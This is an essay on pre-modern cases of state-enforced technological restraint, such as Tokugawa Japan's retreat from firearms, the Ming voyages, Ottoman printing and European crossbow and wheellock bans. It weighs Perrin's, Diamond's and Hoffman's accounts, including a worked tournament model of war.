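# What pre-modern cases reveal about state-enforced technological restraint

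## What it means for a state to give up a technology

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, make or use a technology that is within reach. People and firms make such decisions every day, but governments seldom make them for a whole society. Writers looking for pre-industrial examples return to the same few stories: the shoguns who made Japan give up guns and go back to swords, the Ming emperor who ended China's ocean voyages, the Ottoman sultans who kept out the printing press, and the popes and princes who banned crossbows and concealed pistols in Europe.

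People also cite these stories in arguments about newer technologies. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, wrote the best-known version of the Japanese story, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation, he called Japan's experiment a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb* reviewed his book together with a volume on the dangers of nuclear war. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counted "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" among past cases of restraint relevant to whether anyone could hold back advanced artificial intelligence. The value of these precedents depends on what happened in each case, and "gave up" can describe several quite different events.

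### Restraint and what resembles it

A ruler can refuse to use a technology without banning it. In *The Life of Vespasian*, the Roman biographer Suetonius describes an engineer who offered to move heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian, emperor from 69 to 79, rewarded him for the invention but refused to use it, because he had to feed the poor, who presumably earned their living by hauling. Suetonius mentions no ban on other builders hiring the engineer.

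Suppression is restraint that a ruler imposes on others by issuing an order and enforcing it, so a decree that is never enforced does not count. The Italian city-state of Ferrara attempted suppression in 1522, when it prohibited the wheellock, a gun with a self-igniting lock that a man could carry loaded under his cloak.

Renunciation means giving up a technology already in use. The United States renounced weather control as a weapon after trying it in the Vietnam War, and Maas's Verfassungsblog essay credits treaties with ending the programmes of that era. Renunciation is harder for a society than passing up an untried invention, because people already make their living from a technology in use. In *The Firearm Revolution*, the historian Catherine Fletcher (2026) argues that by the time people in western Europe began to debate whether handguns were useful for self-defence, gunmakers and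 related trades had an interest in keeping them, as did governments that expected another war.

Suppression and renunciation can coincide. A ruler who forces his subjects to hand in guns they have carried for decades suppresses the gun and, if he succeeds, makes his society renounce it. Stopping the first printing press at the border is only suppression, because the ruler's subjects never had the technology to give up.

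Non-adoption is the failure to take up a known technology because people do not want it or it is unprofitable, and it can happen without a ban. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, but most later buyers did not choose them. Maas argues this was because cars with combustion engines came to seem more masculine and appealed to people who dreamed of touring.

Technological loss is the disappearance of a skill that nobody decided to give up. In a talk on the website Edge, Jared Diamond offers Tasmania as the extreme case. Rising seas cut about 4,000 people off from mainland Australia some 10,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the island's archaeological record about 3,000 years ago, although bone needles would have let the islanders sew warm clothes against the snow. Japan's guns are a different case, although Diamond lists them with Tasmania's bone tools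 and Polynesia's pottery. By his own account, Japan's warrior class restricted guns deliberately, cutting the number of licensed gun factories step by step.

Keeping a technology from other people is different from giving it up. Fletcher's *Introducing “Firearms and the State in Sixteenth-Century Italy”* describes how Brescia, a gunmaking centre in northern Italy, required licences for the export of guns. A government that does this intends to keep the weapon. Secrecy and export control protect a lead over rivals, whereas renunciation gives it up, so a ruler with dangerous neighbours has good reason to want secrecy and to fear renunciation. Proof that he locked up his gunsmiths or searched ships for smuggled muskets is therefore poor evidence that he had turned against guns, and may well be evidence that he wanted to keep them.

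Rulers also restrict technologies to certain groups within their own realms. Italian authorities increasingly exempted men of high rank, their bodyguards, and travellers at risk of robbery from the wheellock ban. When peasants lose a weapon but the ruler's arsenal keeps it, the society as a whole still has it.

### The cases

Most of the argument rests on Japan. Portuguese sailors brought the first matchlocks, guns fired by a burning cord, there in 1543, during a long civil war. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarizes Perrin's account, in which Japanese smiths copied the weapon so quickly that by 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle. The usual claim is that the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868, then made gunmaking a state monopoly, allowed only a tiny output, and so took the country back to the sword until Commodore Perry's American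 ships arrived in 1853. In this account, the motive was class, because samurai who had spent their careers on sword, spear and bow objected to peasants who could kill them after brief training. Reason's *The Gun Debate Hasn't Changed in 500 Years* (2026) describes the same upset in Europe, where firearms let commoners with little training challenge aristocrats who had spent their lives mastering expensive arms and armour.

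Between 1405 and 1432, by Diamond's dating, China's Ming dynasty sent seven large fleets to Indonesia, India, Arabia and the east coast of Africa. The usual claim is that a court faction hostile to the navy then prevailed, the emperor stopped the voyages and had the shipyards dismantled, and China lost its tradition of building ocean-going ships.

The Ottoman case concerns printing in Arabic script. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* rejects the allegation that Sultan Bayezid II forbade Muslims to print in the script in 1485 and that Selim I did so again in 1515. According to *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012), the Ottoman state sanctioned such printing only in the eighteenth century, some three hundred years after Gutenberg.

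The crossbow ban dates from the Second Lateran Council, held under Pope Innocent II in 1139. Canon 29, in the translation that EWTN's *History and Text* reproduces, prohibits using "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" against Christians. The penalty is anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church. The popular version, that the Church outlawed the crossbow, omits that the canon also covered archers and applied only to use against Christians.

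Four centuries later, European rulers began restricting the wheellock. According to Fletcher's *The long history of debates about gun control*, Styria, in Austria, introduced the first European restriction specifically on handguns in 1517. The Habsburg territories banned wheellocks in 1518 and Ferrara did the same in 1522. Within a few decades, bans on small wheellocks extended across the Italian peninsula. The claim here is narrower than the one about Japan, because these rulers tried to rid their streets of one kind of gun while their soldiers went on using another.

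The last cases are Roman tales of inventions that an emperor destroyed. Pliny the Elder, in the translation on the website Attalus, passes on a story that somebody found a way to make glass flexible in the reign of Tiberius (14 to 37), and that the artist's workshop was destroyed to protect the value of copper, silver and gold. *Ancient Aluminum Flexible Glass?* (Eggert, 1995) quotes another version by the first-century Roman novelist Petronius, in which the emperor asks the craftsman whether anyone else knows the method and has him beheaded when he says no.

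### Four questions to ask of a claimed case

A state can give up a technology only if the technology was within reach. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, but this was not restraint, because nobody had thought of it. The Roman glass may not have been within reach either, since Eggert, a chemist, knows of no glass composition with the properties in the story. But Maas warns in a Verfassungsblog essay that people look back at a project some state abandoned and assume it could never have worked, when in a few cases the state held off because of the risks, its treaty commitments or public pressure.

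*Was there an order against it?* For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills, because many people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A historian who infers a ban from disuse could make the same mistake. Where an order does survive, its exact scope also matters. Canon 29 covers archers as well as crossbowmen, but it bans the use of their weapons only against Christians.

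A decree alone does not show that a state enforced it. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and firearms, but *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reports a significant gap between the order and what officials did. Orderic Vitalis, a monk who chronicled the period of the Lateran council, doubted that its canons would have much effect. The evidence of enforcement is in administrative records (confiscation lists, licences, records of punishment), and little of it may survive for older cases.

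*Did use fall because of it?* This is the hardest of the four questions, because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the order. Armies buy fewer guns in peacetime, so if a decree against gunmaking follows the end of a civil war, output may drop by the same amount whether or not anyone obeys the decree. Watt raised a similar doubt as soon as Perrin's book came out. He was not at all sure that something that happened during a prolonged peace, in a feudal society closed to the outside world, could show that people control technology.

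### One realm or many, and where production can be stopped

In a centralized realm, one ruler's orders apply everywhere. A fragmented polity is a region of several independent powers that compete for land, trade or people. Fragmentation gives inventors and explorers more potential backers. By Diamond's count, Columbus was refused six times, by Italy, France, Portugal, two Spanish dukes and the Spanish crown, before the crown changed its mind and gave him three small ships. A Chinese admiral who wanted another voyage could ask only one court. Fragmentation also limits the reach of a ban, because a prince can remove weapons from his own armouries but not from his neighbour's.

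Real places do not fit neatly into the two types. Tokugawa Japan was divided into domains, each ruled by a regional lord, or daimyo, with his own army and administration. Yet the shogun was a hegemon, meaning that no rival in or near the realm could challenge him. Sixteenth-century Italy had no hegemon. France and Spain fought over the peninsula from 1494 to 1559, and many of its small states armed local militias with guns in the same decades that they began to worry about wheellocks. In 1139, the pope's decrees reached every Catholic kingdom in Europe, but the kings commanded the crossbowmen.

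How far a ruler can control a technology also depends on how it is made. A chokepoint is a workshop, material or group of experts that is essential to production and that a ruler can control. The emperor in Petronius has an ideal chokepoint, a single craftsman who admits that nobody else knows the secret. In Diamond's version of the Japanese story, the chokepoint is the licensed gun factories, whose number falls from a hundred to three. Italian governments also briefly tried to restrict the production of small wheellocks. Fletcher finds that these restrictions did not last and that the laws applied mainly to people who carried guns, so enforcing them meant policing city gates, churches, fairs and markets instead of a few workshops.

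Central power and chokepoints don't always occur together. An emperor with no rivals may still face a craft that every village smith knows, and a minor prince may own the only workshop that makes a given technology.

### Four views of the cases

Writers who have studied these cases disagree about what they show:

- A society can choose to turn back, as Perrin believed Japan had done.
- Restraint lasts only where there are no rivals to punish it, which is Diamond's conclusion.
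- Rulers block the technologies that threaten their own power, the explanation that Coşgel and colleagues give for Ottoman policy on the press.
- The famous renunciations are mostly legends, a view that draws on Enomoto for Japan's guns and on Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, for the sultans' decrees.

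## The view that a society can choose to turn back

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, a short book for general readers, remains the main text for the belief that a society can master a technology and then deliberately turn back from it. Perrin became interested in the subject as a young soldier in the Korean War. According to the Nippon Foundation, when American troops advanced to the Chinese border, he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the same border several centuries earlier. Americans pictured a samurai as a man with two swords, and Perrin wondered why the samurai had no gun. He published his answer in the book almost thirty years later.

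### Mastery and decline

Perrin's argument works only if the Japanese were good at guns before they gave them up. Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, draws on Perrin's book in *Japanese Gun Control* (1993) and thanks Perrin for comments on a draft, so the article is a fair guide to the argument. In 1543 the lord of Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu, watched a Portuguese visitor shoot a duck. He arranged shooting lessons and within a month had bought both of the visitors' guns. According to a story that Perrin would not vouch for, repeated in the New York Review of Books, the lord's best swordsmith could not copy the spring in the breech and gave his own seventeen-year-old daughter to a Portuguese captain in return for lessons from the ship's armourer.

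Japanese smiths soon improved on the matchlocks they had copied, refining the trigger and spring, enlarging the calibre and devising a cover that let the gun fire in the rain. At Nagashino in 1575, 3,000 peasant conscripts of the warlord Oda Nobunaga stood behind wooden posts and shot down a cavalry charge. According to Watt, Japan could land 40,000 matchlockmen in Korea some twenty years later. Perrin believed that by then Japan probably had more and better guns than any European nation, and more skill in using them, and lagged only in artillery.

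Warriors had reasons to resent this success. Before guns, Kopel writes, fighters introduced themselves and paired off for single combat, in which a man could make his name. Massed gunfire ended this custom. Even Nobunaga refused to use a gun, and the heroes of his wars were still men with swords and spears.

In this account, the Tokugawa shoguns then reduced the supply of guns slowly and indirectly. In 1607 the shogunate created a chokepoint by ordering all makers of guns and gunpowder to work in one town, Nagahama, and to get permission from a commissioner of guns before filling any order. The commissioner approved almost no orders except the government's. Gunsmiths ran out of work and slipped away, some of them to the lord's heirs on Tanegashima. In 1609 the shogunate ordered them back and promised them an annual pension whether they made guns or not. Many took up swordmaking. By 1625 the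 monopoly was secure, and forty-four families of gunsmiths were filling government orders for a few hundred matchlocks a year. Eventually only fifteen families remained, living on repairs.

Kirkus Reviews (1979) admired the patience of this method, by which the shoguns in effect abolished guns without officially banning them. Maas's term "firearms ban" is therefore stronger than Perrin's account.

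Perrin dates the last use of guns in Japanese warfare before the nineteenth century to 1637, when the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in Kyushu. He gives two anecdotes to support his claim that the Japanese then lost interest in guns. Around that time, Dutch traders offered the shogun flintlock pistols, a newer type of gun that strikes its own spark, and Perrin writes that he "was simply not interested". In 1855 an American naval officer, John Rodgers, landed on Tanegashima, whose name had once been a Japanese word for gun, and reported that the islanders "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". The blogger lupusyonderboy quotes both anecdotes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* but doubts that Rodgers could have known much about a country closed for two centuries. Rodgers's remark is also weak evidence because it records one foreigner's impression of one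 island. Even if Perrin is right that the Japanese gave up making and using guns, they kept many of them. The same essay notes that thousands of old matchlocks were still in storehouses when the imperial government replaced the shogunate in 1868, and that the new government refitted them for its own troops.

Japan returned to guns quickly after Commodore Perry's ships appeared in 1853. Each domain hurried to improve its firearms, and once the ports opened in 1854, the Japanese rushed to buy weapons from foreigners. In 1877 the new government's conscripts, most of them commoners with guns, crushed the last large samurai revolt.

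### Why Japan and not Europe

European aristocrats also hated guns, but their resistance failed. Perrin therefore had to explain why Japan was different, and Kopel lists his five reasons. Samurai made up 6 to 10 per cent of the population, whereas Europe's nobles never exceeded 1 per cent, so the warrior class's grievances counted for more in Japan. The country was also hard to invade. It lay a hundred miles by sea from Korea and five hundred from China, its soldiers had a fearsome reputation, and swords and bows were enough to defend it.

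Perrin's other reasons concern Japanese values. The sword embodied a samurai's honour so fully that when the government wanted to honour the four leading gunsmiths, it gave them swords. Guns were associated with the West when the country was turning against outside influences, especially Christianity. Japanese society also prized aesthetics, and a swordsman moved gracefully, while the manuals taught gunners to crouch and kneel in positions that Kirkus Reviews called ungraceful.

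The Nippon Foundation's author found some truth in Perrin's reasons but thought them insufficient. The author argued that a nation's existence depends on its readiness for war, so ethical or aesthetic views alone can hardly explain why a people would give up its best weapon. Perrin has a good reply, because his reasons also include the protection of the sea. Safety from invasion left the samurai free to follow their tastes in choosing which weapon to keep. Safety alone does not explain the choice, since other island peoples have been safe without giving up anything. This is the most persuasive version of the view because it admits that circumstances allowed the choice without claiming that they determined it.

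It also raises the question of who chose. Perrin writes of the Japanese, but at most a tenth of them had a grievance, and the shogunate gave the orders. lupusyonderboy warns that the men who recoiled were warriors appalled that poor people could kill their betters, though modern readers may be tempted to imagine an enlightened nation recoiling from carnage. If Perrin is right, a ruling class suppressed a weapon that threatened its standing, and the country as a whole renounced it.

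### The lesson for the nuclear age

In an afterword, Perrin argued against the theory that people will inevitably use any technology they have developed. In Watt's example, the theory implies that once people learn how to alter DNA, they are bound to do so and will never stop. One clear counterexample would refute the theory, and Perrin thought he had found one. He concluded that people are not "the passive victims of their own knowledge and skills" to the degree that Westerners tend to believe. Rain quotes his line that progress is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop".

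Perrin's other conclusion, that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with prosperous and civilized life", is much harder to draw from this history. Watt saw no way that the disappearance of guns proved it, and he was right, because gunmaking was one trade among many and total output cannot be inferred from its decline. The New York Review of Books observed that city merchants came to hold most of the country's economic power during the same two centuries of peace, which suggests that commerce did well while gunmaking declined. Perrin would have needed evidence on incomes and production across Tokugawa Japan to support his claim.

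In 1979 readers had nuclear weapons in mind. Rain advised them to read Perrin first, for historical context, and then *The Dangers of Nuclear War*, in which fifteen scientists, military leaders and policy designers described the world's arsenals and called for the political will to avoid using them, which the reviewer called an otherwise inconceivable leap of faith. Perrin was more careful and conceded that guns in Japan were "no exact analogy" to nuclear weapons. The New York Review of Books expected the book to appeal to ecologists and other sceptics of technological advance. It also offered a second Japanese case, the constitution of 1946, whose Article 9 it read as a permanent refusal of the sophisticated weapons that great powers think essential. The nuclear reading lasted until at least 2003, when MIT OpenCourseWare posted a discussion sheet asking students how Japan had turned back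 the gun and what they could learn from it to save themselves "from destruction and dehumanization".

lupusyonderboy has made the best case for the analogy. A modern country that gets rid of its guns still belongs to a world full of them. Tokugawa Japan was so closed that it was nearly a world of its own, so disarming its warring houses looks a little like disarming the Earth's warring powers. The comparison is clever, but in Japan a single government stood above the houses and disarmed them, and no government stands above the nuclear states.

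Most early reviewers accepted the story itself. Kirkus Reviews called it history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock. In a blurb on the bookseller ValoreBooks's page, Edwin Reischauer, a leading American historian of Japan and former ambassador there, called the book thought-provoking and a delight to read, though the blurb does not show that he agreed with it. Japanese firearms specialists were cool towards the book and, according to the Nippon Foundation, dismissed it by pointing out a few minor factual errors. Conrad Totman, another historian of Japan, gave the most damaging response, writing in his review that "Guns went out of style because war ended."

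This objection hardly matters to lupusyonderboy, who would be content for the world to scrap its nuclear weapons because they had gone out of style. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repeat the result. Campaigners can hope for similar orders against other weapons if the shogunate's orders ended gunmaking, but if peace ended it, they must first bring about peace, and disarmament will then largely follow without such orders.

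### The same story on both sides of the gun debate

Perrin's book found a second use in arguments about civilian guns. In a chapter of 2012 that Enomoto summarizes at length, Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conversion, awarded Japan "the prize for the most successful gun-control programme". He drew four lessons from it for countries trying to control small arms today:

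- Treat guns and violence as separate problems. The Tokugawa authorities suppressed firearms but left some outlet for fighting, so a samurai could kill a commoner if he reported it fully and used no gun.
- Give local powers a reason to help. The lords of the domains feared an armed populace as much as the shogun did, and enforced his policy out of self-interest.
- Build the policy into people's values. The Japanese came to regard guns as unmanly and dishonourable, and Ashkenazi thought this might be among the most critical elements.
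- Make people feel safe, because those who fear for their lives will not hand in their weapons.

Kenki Adachi, a scholar of international relations at Ritsumeikan University, explained the role of values through what he called norm-grafting, in which people accept a new rule more easily when its backers attach it to one they already hold. He argued that the rule against guns took hold in Japan because people associated it with the samurai code and its cult of the sword. His account turns one of Perrin's reasons into a technique reformers elsewhere might copy, provided they can find a value as strong as the samurai's attachment to the sword.

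Kopel drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He noted that disarmament came with other controls. Hideyoshi forbade peasants to leave their land without permission. Under the Tokugawa, neighbours in groups of five policed one another's religion and weapons, and a samurai could kill a disrespectful commoner on the spot. Kopel argued that the abolition of guns probably would not have succeeded in a country with a free economy or a free political system. He saw modern Japan's strict gun laws as part of the same culture of submission to authority, and doubted that the United States could easily replicate them. His argument seriously challenges Ashkenazi's, because the lessons about local interests and shared values come from a society in which commoners had little say over either.

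Neither man questioned whether the guns had gone. Neil Cooper, a professor of security studies at Bradford, also wrote of their almost total disappearance, and Karp (2017) opened an article on modern Japan by stating that the country had eradicated virtually all firearms four hundred years earlier. David Hemenway of Harvard dated the renunciation from the late sixteenth century, when Japanese gunners were invading Korea. Writers on both sides of the gun debate accepted the claim, but Ashkenazi, Cooper, Hemenway, Adachi and Kopel all relied on Perrin, as Enomoto shows, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence in his book. Historians of Japan who have worked in the archives reject his account.

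### A real decline, and a choice behind it

Perrin's conclusion about steering technology depends on two facts, one of which is that guns really declined. An end to shooting in battle would not be enough to show this, since the Japanese fought almost no battles after 1637. Gunmaking would need to have shrunk, and guns would need to have become scarce among people who would otherwise have owned them. Matchlocks in regular use in the villages would seriously weaken his case, though those rusting in a government storehouse do it little harm.

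The other claim is that somebody chose the decline and brought it about. Perrin's best evidence for this is the episode of the runaway gunsmiths. The government paid the smiths pensions to stay in Nagahama, where it could watch them, and some of those who fled had found work with a regional lord, so the shogun was probably not the only customer. If he had been, the government could have let the smiths move into other trades. Alexander Astroth has since defended the claim that policy, not peace, ended Japanese gunmaking. Yet the pensions would also have suited a shogunate that wanted to disarm its rivals and keep guns for itself.

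## The view that restraint lasts only without rivals

Perrin counted the sea among his five reasons for Japan's choice, because it left the samurai free to fight with the weapons they preferred. Jared Diamond thought the sea explained nearly everything. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he pointed out that some European rulers also despised guns and tried to restrict them. They failed because neighbours with guns would soon have overrun any country without them. Japan could do without guns because it was populous and isolated, but only until Perry's ships ended its isolation. On this view, the lack of rivals able to exploit Japan's choice matters much more than the samurai's feelings about swords.

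### A divided continent

The argument grew out of a comparison between Europe and China. In Prospect's *Disunity is strength*, Diamond describes a medieval China that led the world in technology and whose inventions included cast iron, the compass, gunpowder, paper and printing. In *How to Get Rich*, a talk for Edge, he uses the later histories of the two regions to ask whether people work best as one large unit or several small ones. He favours some division, and uses Columbus's search for a backer as his example.

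In *Why Europe and the West?* (2006), Landes wrote that China missed two chances to match Europe. It could have built a self-sustaining process of discovery on its own traditions, or learned from European science after foreigners arrived in the sixteenth century. In *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998), he traced Europe's different path partly to the fall of Rome, which left the continent to many rulers who had to compete for subjects. A prince who mistreated his merchants and craftsmen could lose them to a neighbour.

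In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr named Cardwell's Law after Donald Cardwell, a historian of technology who had observed that no nation stays very inventive for long by historical standards. Mokyr put much of the blame on people who profit from existing methods and resist new ones. When one government rules a whole region, their resistance can stop progress throughout it. On a divided continent, another society can take the lead, as the Low Countries and then Britain did after northern Italy lost it. Europe could therefore stay inventive for centuries even though no single society in it did.

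Cardwell's Law is about where inventions come from, and it could hold even if no ruler suffered for declining one. Diamond's argument about guns also requires rivals who take land, trade or people from a ruler who declines them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has generalized this argument under the name military-economic adaptationism. In his account, societies differ in the technologies they use and how they organize around them, and some of these arrangements make a society richer or stronger in war. Stronger societies conquer or outgrow weaker ones, and the weaker ones that survive often do so by copying them. Eventually nearly everyone uses the successful technologies, including people who would have preferred a world without them. Societies can choose freely only where this competition is weak.

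New Zealand shows how quickly rivals can force a society to adopt a weapon. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel Today* (2003), an afterword to his book, Diamond uses the Musket Wars, fought between Māori tribes from 1818 into the 1830s, to illustrate how powerful technologies spread. Tribes that had bought muskets from European traders attacked tribes that had none, and the victims had to get their own muskets or submit. Even a tribe that disliked muskets as much as any samurai did could have refused them for only a few years.

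Dafoe's theory allows more choice than its critics usually assume. He thinks writers who stress choice and writers who stress compulsion can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. A historian who follows one court for ten years will see people making decisions, but the effects of competition stand out across a whole continent over several centuries. Perrin's Japan is consistent with this theory, because Dafoe claims only that people will use their inventions when rivals press them hard enough. The theory also covers only technologies that affect wealth or military strength. A prince's ban on pistols in the streets, for example, gives his rivals little advantage if his soldiers keep their muskets.

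### Hoffman's tournament

Rivalry alone does not guarantee better weapons. The historian Paul Kennedy attributed Europe's military lead to its persistent rivalries and competitive markets. Eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and a busy arms market, but it took most of its new weapons and tactics from the West. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, tried to explain the difference with a mathematical model of war as a tournament between two rulers.

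At the start of their reigns, both rulers decide simultaneously whether to be warlike. The winner takes a prize P, which may be glory, territory or a trading advantage, and the loser gets nothing. Taking part requires a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. Each ruler then chooses an amount of resources z to put into fighting, at a cost of c per unit. This unit cost is political and includes resistance to conscription and taxes. Ruler 1's unit cost is no higher than Ruler 2's (c₁ ≤ c₂).

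A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of all the resources in the war. If both take part, ruler 1 can expect to earn

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

and ruler 2 can expect the same with the subscripts exchanged. Each keeps adding resources until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. When both have done so, their total effort is

Z = P/(c₁ + c₂)

and ruler 2, who has the higher costs, wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂). After paying for his resources, but before the fixed cost, he expects to keep P multiplied by the square of that probability. Fighting is worth his while only if this amount covers b, which gives the condition for war:

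P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

Suppose that the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers have a unit cost of 1. Both fight, because the prize is above the 40 needed to make fighting worthwhile. Each puts in 25 units, for a total effort of 50, and expects a net gain of 15. If ruler 2's unit cost rises to 3, he would need a prize of at least 160 to fight. If he fought anyway, he would win a quarter of the time and lose 3.75 on average. So he stays out, and ruler 1 takes the prize, spending only his fixed cost. Total effort drops from 50 to zero, and ruler 1, now the stronger of the two, gains 90 instead of 15.

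Changing the other numbers shows two further situations that matter for the historical cases. The prize is 100 throughout.

| Situation | b | c₁ | c₂ | Smallest prize that brings war | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 10 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| One ruler much weaker | 10 | 1 | 3 | 160 | 0 |
| Equal rivals far apart | 30 | 1 | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| Equal rivals who struggle to raise taxes | 10 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

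Distance raises the fixed cost, because a ruler who wants to invade a country across the sea must first build a fleet. Two equally strong rulers may then leave each other alone. The last row is Hoffman's explanation of India. Evenly matched rulers will fight even when both find it hard to raise money, because the outbreak of war depends on the ratio of their unit costs. But their spending on the war depends on the level of those costs, so the rulers in this row spend a fifth as much as the rivals with lower costs.

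The model also shows why rivals find it hard to hold back together. Equal rulers who each put in 25 units of effort have the same even odds as they would with 5 each, but at 5 each could expect to gain 35 instead of 15. If one of them kept to 5, however, the other could raise his effort to 17 and expect about 50. Neither can safely keep to an agreement to limit effort unless something makes the other keep to it too.

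Hoffman gives historical reasons why such bargains failed. Kings enjoyed the glory of a victory while their subjects bore most of the burden. Many of the spoils also could not be shared, since nobody could win glory without a fight. In 1715, during negotiations to end the Great Northern War, Peter the Great told his envoy that he would not consider returning Riga to Sweden, because that would endanger St Petersburg and his other conquests. However, Hoffman rules out one route to mutual restraint by assuming that rulers play the game once per reign. He acknowledges that other outcomes are possible in theory if they play it repeatedly, but thinks that foreign policy changed too much from one ruler to the next for this to matter. The model is therefore weak evidence that long-lived rivals could never agree to restrain themselves.

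Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, doubts on his blog that European kings cared more for glory than Alexander, Genghis Khan or Hideyoshi did. Hoffman already concedes in his article that rulers elsewhere could be as obsessed with it. Turchin's explanation is closer to Dafoe's. He argues that when war threatens a society's existence, it selects for militaristic societies, whatever their rulers learned as boys. Europe's great powers fit this less well than the Māori tribes do. By Hoffman's count, no major European monarch lost his throne through defeat in a foreign war between 1500 and 1790. Ambition and copying seem to have kept these kings armed more than fear of extinction did. But they all had guns, so their survival cannot show what would have happened to a king who gave them up.

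### Learning by fighting

Hoffman connects military spending to technology through learning by doing. He argues that until at least the eighteenth century, armies improved their weapons mainly by using them, keeping what worked and copying whoever had beaten them. For example, wars in the late fifteenth century led to lighter cannon that crews could move on carriages and fire from them.

In the model, each unit of resources gives one random draw from a range of possible improvements, and the best draw becomes the new state of the art. If the improvements are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a single draw averages 50, the best of nine averages 90 and the best of ninety-nine averages 99. More fighting produces better weapons, but each gain is smaller as the technology nears the limit of what people know how to do. Guns were new and had much more room for improvement than mounted archery, which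 dated from about 800 BC and had almost none left. The rulers' successors copy the best innovation of the last reign and start with equal technology, so improvements accumulate only while the wars continue.

Hoffman's figures show that European military technology improved rapidly. Between 1600 and 1750 the effective rate of fire of a French infantryman rose at least sixfold, as flintlocks with ramrods and paper cartridges replaced matchlocks, and bayonets allowed musketeers to replace pikemen. Hoffman calculates that this amounts to labour productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year, which is comparable to growth in modern economies. The firepower of English warships, relative to their crews and capital, rose by 0.4 per cent a year between 1588 and 1680, while productivity in major sectors of pre-industrial economies typically grew by 0.1 per cent a year or less.

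He also finds that rulers who could not keep up lost more often. The Ottomans lost 30 per cent of their 23 wars between 1500 and 1699 and 56 per cent of their nine wars in the following century. Russia imported western officers and cannon founders and drafted serfs into its army, and its share of defeats fell from 36 per cent of 11 wars to 12 per cent of 17. The numbers of wars are small, and by Hoffman's test a change as large as the Ottoman one would come up by chance about one time in eleven. The results fit the claim that rivals punish weakness, but they come from states that wanted better weapons and differed in their ability to pay for them, not from states that had chosen to go without.

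### Stagnation without a ban

The Tokugawa shoguns had no one left to fight at home. Fighting abroad would have required a powerful navy, as Hideyoshi had found when his invasions of Korea failed in the 1590s. Hoffman treats the expense of that navy as a fixed cost too high for any likely prize. His model therefore predicts that Japanese gun technology would stop improving after 1603 even if no shogun issued an order against it.

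Hoffman thinks the record supports this view. The Japanese discovered volley fire, in which ranks of musketeers take turns shooting to keep up nearly constant fire, some twenty years before Europeans did. Under the Tokugawa, war ended, this kind of innovation stopped, and taxes fell as a share of farm output. Hoffman argues that a change in values cannot explain so sudden a stop, because the Japanese remained strongly attached to martial values. He also rejects the story that the shoguns banished guns. They disarmed the population but kept guns themselves and required the lords to keep them.

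This is the model's most useful result for comparing cases. If a hegemon's guns stayed the same for two centuries, a historian cannot conclude that the hegemon suppressed them, because the same thing would happen if he simply had no enemies. Evidence of suppression has to come from other sources, such as orders that cut production faster or further than peace would have done.

But the model cannot fully replace Perrin's explanation. A ruler without opponents has no more reason to improve swords than guns, so Perrin's other reasons are still needed to explain a return to the sword, if there was one. The model also covers only what rulers spend on war, so it cannot predict how many guns farmers and hunters would want in peacetime. Their demand could have kept many gunsmiths in business.

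This view also applies to a period when armies learned mostly by fighting. Hoffman notes that improving weapons through research became easier after 1800. A later hegemon could therefore have kept improving its weapons in peacetime if it had a reason to pay for the research.

### China's wars

Hoffman's treatment of China has drawn the most detailed criticism. By his count, China was at war with foreign enemies 56 per cent of the time between 1500 and 1799, about as often as France or England. Without wars against nomads, the figure is 3 per cent. He leaves those wars out because he considers guns nearly useless against horsemen who had no cities to besiege and could ride off into the steppe. On this account, China's rulers fought often but had little reason to improve their guns.

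Andrade (2016), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, objects that Chinese armies had used guns successfully against nomads since the fourteenth century, and that officials designed shorter, faster-firing guns for this purpose, including some that soldiers could use on horseback. Hoffman's count also omits most wars inside China, including those against rebels and pirates. Andrade argues that these wars included some of the most intense fighting in Chinese history, and that gun technology changed extremely quickly during them. If he is right, the 3 per cent figure is almost worthless as a measure of how much practice Chinese gunners had.

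Andrade also questions Hoffman's claim, made in related work, that guns cost more in China than in Europe. The claim depends on two prices from one official source in northern China, written during heavy fighting, when guns were scarce. Southern provinces with a strong metalworking tradition may well have made them more cheaply. The criticism is fair, but the unit cost in the tournament model is the political cost of raising resources, and Hoffman has better evidence for that. In 1776 China's central government controlled taxes worth about 7 grams of silver per head, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England. Hoffman admits that these figures have another possible explanation, since a government with less to gain from war would also collect less.

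Hoffman argues that innovations spread most easily among small states close to one another. Andrade counters with the Portuguese-style guns that Chinese officials captured on the south coast in 1522. The officials sent the guns 1,500 miles north, and Beijing was producing similar models by the following year. The case also counts against Landes, at least on weapons, because the Ming court learned from the foreigners almost as soon as it had fought them.

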